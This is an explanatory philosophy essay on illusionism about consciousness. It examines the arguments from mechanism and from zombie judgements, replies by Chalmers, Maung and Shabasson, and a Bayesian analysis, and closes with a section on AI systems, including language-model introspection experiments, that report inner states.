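When a woman burns her hand and says "that hurts", a chain of events in her brain leads to the words. The argument from mechanism is about that chain:

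1. To think about her pain, remember it or tell anyone about it, she needs a brain that represents it.
2. Representing something is a physical process.
3. Any physical process can misfire, so her brain could represent a pain that isn't there.
4. So anything she thinks or says about her pain could be false.

Frankish supports the first step with his imagined creature that has felt qualities but doesn't represent them, which he calls a representational zombie. It could not notice its own pain, so people who notice theirs must be representing it. He adds that nobody can check these representations by introspecting, and that scientists who examine the brain from outside find nothing like the qualities it represents. (The second point carries little weight, since most realists don't expect a feeling to look like one on a brain scan.)

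Other illusionists defend the third step by asking how certainty could travel through a brain. When a refrigerator is loud, its motor shakes the air, the air moves the eardrum, and signals from the ear change other parts of the brain until the person says "that's loud". Any link in this chain could fail. Even if one group of neurons somehow had infallible knowledge of a pain, it would have to pass that knowledge to other neurons to affect speech or memory, and a stray gamma ray could alter the message on the way. The neurons that produce the words could therefore never be certain.

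A realist might say that the infallible knowledge stays in the first group. But then that group could not tell anyone what it knew, including the rest of the person and its own later self. Illusionists doubt even this is possible, because a gamma ray could also strike inside the group. They challenge realists to draw a circuit that could not be wrong about its own state and also knows this about itself.

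An agent can always be right about something without being certain that it is. For example, a programmer could build a software agent that never misperceives the tiles around it in a simulated world. But if the agent reasons well, it should not be completely certain of this, because the programmer may have made a mistake, and so may anyone who tried to prove that the program was correct.

### What a gamma ray could not do

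The third step is too strong as it stands. Saying Barz's sentence "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now" requires lungs, a tongue and a brain, all of which can fail. Suppose a gamma ray makes the speaker say "shoo-be-doo-be-dee" instead. The sentence is then about the new sounds, so it is still true. The ray could also silence her, or make her say that she is *not* uttering those sounds, which would be a different, false sentence. But it could not make her say the original sentence falsely.

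If some beliefs contain the experiences they are about, changing the experience also changes what the belief is about. A gamma ray might turn an experience of red into one of green, but the belief would then be about green. So a purely physical mind could have a few beliefs that cannot be false.

However, this protection does not extend to what the person later says or remembers about the colour. She also has to reason to work out that her belief is protected, and a gamma ray could disrupt that reasoning. The argument from mechanism therefore shows that nobody can put a belief about experience into words, store it or recognise it as protected without some risk of error, but it doesn't show that every such belief could be false.

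### The charge that acquaintance makes no difference

Many realists reject the comparison with the refrigerator. They think a person is acquainted with her pain, and that acquaintance cannot misfire because it is not a causal process.

Frankish agrees that a realist has to say this if she wants the existence of felt qualities to be beyond doubt, since no causal process could exclude every possibility of error. But he thinks acquaintance would then be "psychologically inert". She can think about her pain only through a fallible representation, so the certainty that acquaintance provides would never affect her thoughts. If she lost her acquaintance overnight but kept all her representations, she would insist in the morning that she still had it.

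Frankish also argues that people's reactions shape how their experiences feel. Suppose a man loves oysters until they make him ill, and afterwards they taste different to him. Frankish says acquaintance theorists have to claim that the man's new reaction has changed only what he thinks about the taste, not the taste itself. But then the man can be wrong about how oysters taste to him, which acquaintance was supposed to prevent. This objection is less convincing, because the man feels the disgust as well. An acquaintance theorist can say that the man is acquainted with the disgust too, and that it has blended with the taste.

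A third objection concerns who is acquainted with the pain. When cognitive scientists say that information is available to a person, they mean roughly that her brain has made it available for the flexible control of thought and action. This kind of availability requires representations. Acquaintance seems to need a subject who exists before the brain represents anything, and Frankish finds such a subject deeply mysterious. We could just as easily imagine that a stone has one. He suspects that this subject is a fiction that introspection creates.

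Realists who think an experience can be part of a belief have an answer to the objection that acquaintance makes no difference. On their view, the woman could not have her belief without the experience that is part of it, so the experience makes a difference to what she believes. But it is less clear how the experience makes a difference to what she says.

### What a zombie would say

A zombie duplicate of the woman would also cry out and say that her hand hurt. If she were a philosopher, it would write the same papers about the mystery of consciousness. This suggests an argument that illusionists can use against realists:

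1. A zombie would say and judge the same things about experience as its human twin.
2. So the physical events that they share can explain those judgements without any felt qualities.
3. If people would make a judgement whether or not it was true, the fact that they make it is no evidence that it is true.
4. So people's judgements are no evidence that felt qualities exist.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Chalmers compares it to arguments about religion. If psychologists could explain why people believe in God without supposing that God exists, it seems believers could be right only by luck.

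Chalmers described the underlying problem in 1996. People make judgements about consciousness, yet consciousness seems irrelevant to why they make them. Maung calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement and thinks it is the real motivation for illusionism. In a 2008 passage that Chalmers quotes, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if Chalmers's experiences have no effect on his body, then what his body writes about consciousness is true only because of "a separate and additional miracle".

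Chalmers replies that an explanation can leave something out in several ways, and that not all of them cast doubt on it. He uses beliefs about tables to show this:

| How an explanation might leave tables out | Does this happen with beliefs about tables? | Would it cast doubt on them? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not mention tables. | Yes, if it describes only neurons or atoms. | No |
| Everything it mentions could have happened without a table. | Yes, if it describes only the believer's brain. | No |
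| Tables play no part in causing what it describes. | No | Yes, if the next row is also true |
| Tables are not part of what it describes, and nothing it describes is part of a table. | No, if it describes the atoms in the table. | Yes, if the row above is also true |

If zombies are possible, experience is missing from the explanation in the first two ways. The debunking argument succeeds only if experience is also missing in the last two.

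### Putting experience back into the explanation

Physicalist realists can reject the first step of the argument. They think the woman's pain is a physical state, so an exact physical duplicate of her would be in pain too, and zombies are impossible. On their view, an explanation that lists the firing of certain neurons includes the pain under another name, just as a list of atoms can include a table.

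This is the simplest reply, and Frankish presents the zombie version of the argument as a problem only for people who think felt qualities are non-physical. His complaint about physicalists is that they have found a cause for the woman's belief but still have to show that the belief describes its cause correctly. The séance spectator's belief in ectoplasm also has a cause, but misdescribes it.

Chalmers can't use the physicalist's reply, because he thinks zombies are possible. One of his answers is that a zombie doesn't share its twin's beliefs. In his view, the woman's belief contains an experience that the zombie's lacks, so any explanation of her belief must include that experience. Frankish accepts that the two beliefs may differ in content, but he points out that the zombie's belief would have the same causes and effects, and that the zombie would hold it with the same conviction.

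Chalmers accepts that his answer leaves an uncomfortable problem, which he restates in terms of intuitions, his word for dispositions to judge and report things. A zombie would share these dispositions. If something independent of consciousness explains why people are disposed to say that they are conscious, and they are conscious, then it looks like a coincidence that they are right.

A dualist could say that the match between people's words and their feelings is no coincidence, because laws of nature connect brain states with experiences. But under different laws, the brain states that produce agony might have produced pleasure, and people would still have screamed and called it agony. It therefore seems lucky that our laws make words and feelings match. Chalmers suggests that beliefs that depend on laws of nature may always involve some luck, but he finds this case more worrying than most.

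Chalmers prefers the answer that experience helps cause people's judgements. A description of a computer program doesn't mention electricity, but in an ordinary computer electricity carries out the program. In the same way, a scientist might explain people's judgements without mentioning experience, even though experience carries out some of the steps. Chalmers calls this realizationism, and admits that nobody has shown how it would work in detail. The comparison also reveals a weakness, because a computer built from gears would give the same answers, so the program seems to explain them and the electricity seems unnecessary.

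The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has suggested a way to avoid this. In her view, experiences are causal powers by nature, so pain, for example, might essentially be something that makes creatures try to avoid it. On the strongest version of this view, nothing else could play the role that experience plays in us, so there would be no lucky match to explain. But zombies would then apparently be impossible, and dualists would lose their best-known argument.

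### Two thirsty travellers

Maung tries to answer the debunking argument while granting that experience has no causal influence on people's judgements. He imagines someone crossing a desert who believes there is water ahead only because he is desperately thirsty. There is water ahead, but he is right by luck. If he had believed it because he had seen water there before, his belief would have been justified, since the water would have helped to cause it. If a person's pain plays no part in causing her judgements about it, she seems to be in the same position as the traveller who is right by luck.

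Maung thinks she isn't, because something can explain a belief without causing it. Following Gertler, he thinks a judgement about pain can quote the pain, a view close to Balog's. A quoted phrase does not cause the sentence it is part of, but it helps explain what the sentence means. If the woman's pain is part of her judgement in this way, it is no accident that the judgement is true, and being acquainted with the pain justifies her in making it.

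This is a good answer if people have such judgements, but it doesn't explain why the woman says "that hurts", since the zombie says it too. The zombie could also recite Maung's argument and claim that its own judgements contain experiences. The illusionist will ask how the woman knows that she is different from the zombie.

She can reply that she doesn't have to convince a zombie to be justified. People who are awake can know they are awake, even though a dreamer might say the same thing with equal confidence. That reply is reasonable, and it means the debunking argument does not refute her. But it would not persuade an illusionist, who thinks everyone is in the zombie's position.

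### Having a pain and knowing about it

Whether experience causes, justifies or forms part of a belief, realists assume that having an experience and knowing about it can fit together somehow. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that they can't. He considers four ways in which a realist could combine them, and objects to each:

| What consciousness involves | Shabasson's objection |
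|---|---|
| An experience, and an awareness of it that could be mistaken | The experience would make no difference to what things were like for the person. |
| The awareness alone | It would not be about anything. |
| The experience alone | The person would be unaware of it, so it would not be like anything for her. |
| An experience, and an awareness of it that could not be mistaken | Nobody could define an experience without going round in a circle. |

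Shabasson supports the first objection by imagining a chamber that people enter for ten minutes. On one setting, a person is in agony, but the machine makes her awareness present the agony as intense pleasure. On the other, she is in a state of intense pleasure that her awareness presents as agony. Shabasson expects that you would choose the first setting. If so, he says, you care only about how your experience is presented to you, not about the experience itself.

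A realist should ask what "presents" means. If it means only that the person judges her agony to be pleasant, the first setting is horrifying, because she would spend ten minutes in agony while believing she was enjoying herself. If it means that the ten minutes would feel pleasant, the first setting is the right choice, but then it is no longer clear that she is in agony. Fallibilists can also say that small mistakes about experience are possible without accepting that complete reversals are.

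Shabasson argues against the third combination with an example adapted from Frankish, about two anaesthetics for knee surgery. The old one prevents pain, while the new one lets the pain occur but prevents the patient from becoming aware of it. He thinks nobody could care which one they got. Most people probably would consider them equally good, which is some evidence that a pain has to involve awareness. But someone who agrees with Armstrong that pains can go unnoticed has a reason to prefer the old one.

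Shabasson's last objection is aimed at realists who believe in infallible acquaintance. On their view, he says, a person always knows that her experience is an experience, so this knowledge belongs in the definition. An experience would be a state that has certain other features and *that the person knows to be an experience*. But she can know that her state is an experience only if it is one, so we would have to find out whether it is one before we could apply the definition. Shabasson compares this to defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, an example he takes from the philosopher J. A. Burgess. He concludes that there could be no such experiences.

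This doesn't follow. A married person always has a spouse who is also married. Including that fact in the definition of "married person" would make the definition circular, but married people still exist. A definition also doesn't have to include every feature that a thing must have. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, but we can define it by its sides alone. Similarly, an experience might have some other feature that guarantees that the person is aware of it.

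Shabasson claims only that illusionism is *probably* true, because he can't rule out an explanation of consciousness beyond human understanding. His four objections don't establish even that, but they do identify something that realists find hard to explain. He quotes Joseph Levine, who believes in felt qualities and thinks the redness of an experience can't be separated from the awareness of it, but admits that he can't explain how the two could be inseparable.

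### Artificial systems that report inner states

If judgements about experience can arise without experience, people should be able to build a system that makes them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris made a small attempt in 2017. According to Chalmers, they gave a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from rules, principles from his own work and Kammerer's. The program produced simple reports that were similar in structure to some things people say about their experience. It is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. Chalmers concludes that if more advanced systems follow the same pattern, we should be wary of treating a machine's puzzlement about consciousness as a sign that it is conscious. The program does not show that human judgements arise in the same way.

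Researchers have also tested whether language models can report what is happening inside them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. They altered a model's internal activity in a way associated with one of 821 concepts, such as bread, and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". Qwen said yes in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on where in the network they made the change, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time. About three-quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injected thought in any of the 80 trials without an injection. But at many places in the network, the change made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought, and at one of the more convincing settings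 it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what. They could check the answers because they knew what they had injected, but nobody can check reports of felt qualities this way.

### From "could be false" to "probably false"

The belief in felt qualities can be uncertain without being mistaken, though people sometimes argue as if it must be one or the other. A woman can't be certain that she has a brother, since her family might have been deceiving her all her life, but it is still very likely that she has one. In *Inflate and Explode*, Schwitzgebel (2020) accuses illusionists of a related mistake, which is to demand that consciousness have some dubious property, such as being impossible to doubt, and then deny that consciousness exists because nothing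 has that property.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers "it doesn't exist" from "we can't be certain" alone, but Frankish's argument from anomaly also relies on the premise that felt qualities resist physical explanation. Given that premise, he thinks even a "remote possibility" that we are wrong about them makes it reasonable to infer that we are.

Bayes's theorem shows what this inference depends on. Let *p* be the probability a philosopher gives to the existence of felt qualities, based on everything she knows apart from introspection and the fact that people believe in them. Assume that people would certainly believe in felt qualities if they existed, and let *q* be the probability that people would believe in them even if they didn't. Once she takes people's belief into account, her new probability is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

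| Starting probability (*p*) | Chance of the belief without felt qualities (*q*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, she starts out thinking that felt qualities are very unlikely and that a universal mistake is possible but remote. She ends up fairly confident, though not certain, that felt qualities exist. So a remote possibility of error is not enough for Frankish's conclusion unless felt qualities seemed even less likely to begin with.

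The other two rows show what happens if the debunking argument succeeds. People would then have believed in felt qualities even if there were none, so *q* is 100% and their belief doesn't change the probability that felt qualities exist. A philosopher who started at 1% stays there and will probably become an illusionist. One who started at 50% has lost a reason to believe in felt qualities, but the argument hasn't given her any evidence against them. To convince her, an illusionist has to defend the low starting figure, perhaps by arguing that physics leaves no room for felt qualities.

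Chalmers would object to the whole calculation because he counts the pain itself as evidence, not just people's belief in felt qualities. An illusionist will reply that a zombie would describe its evidence in the same words.
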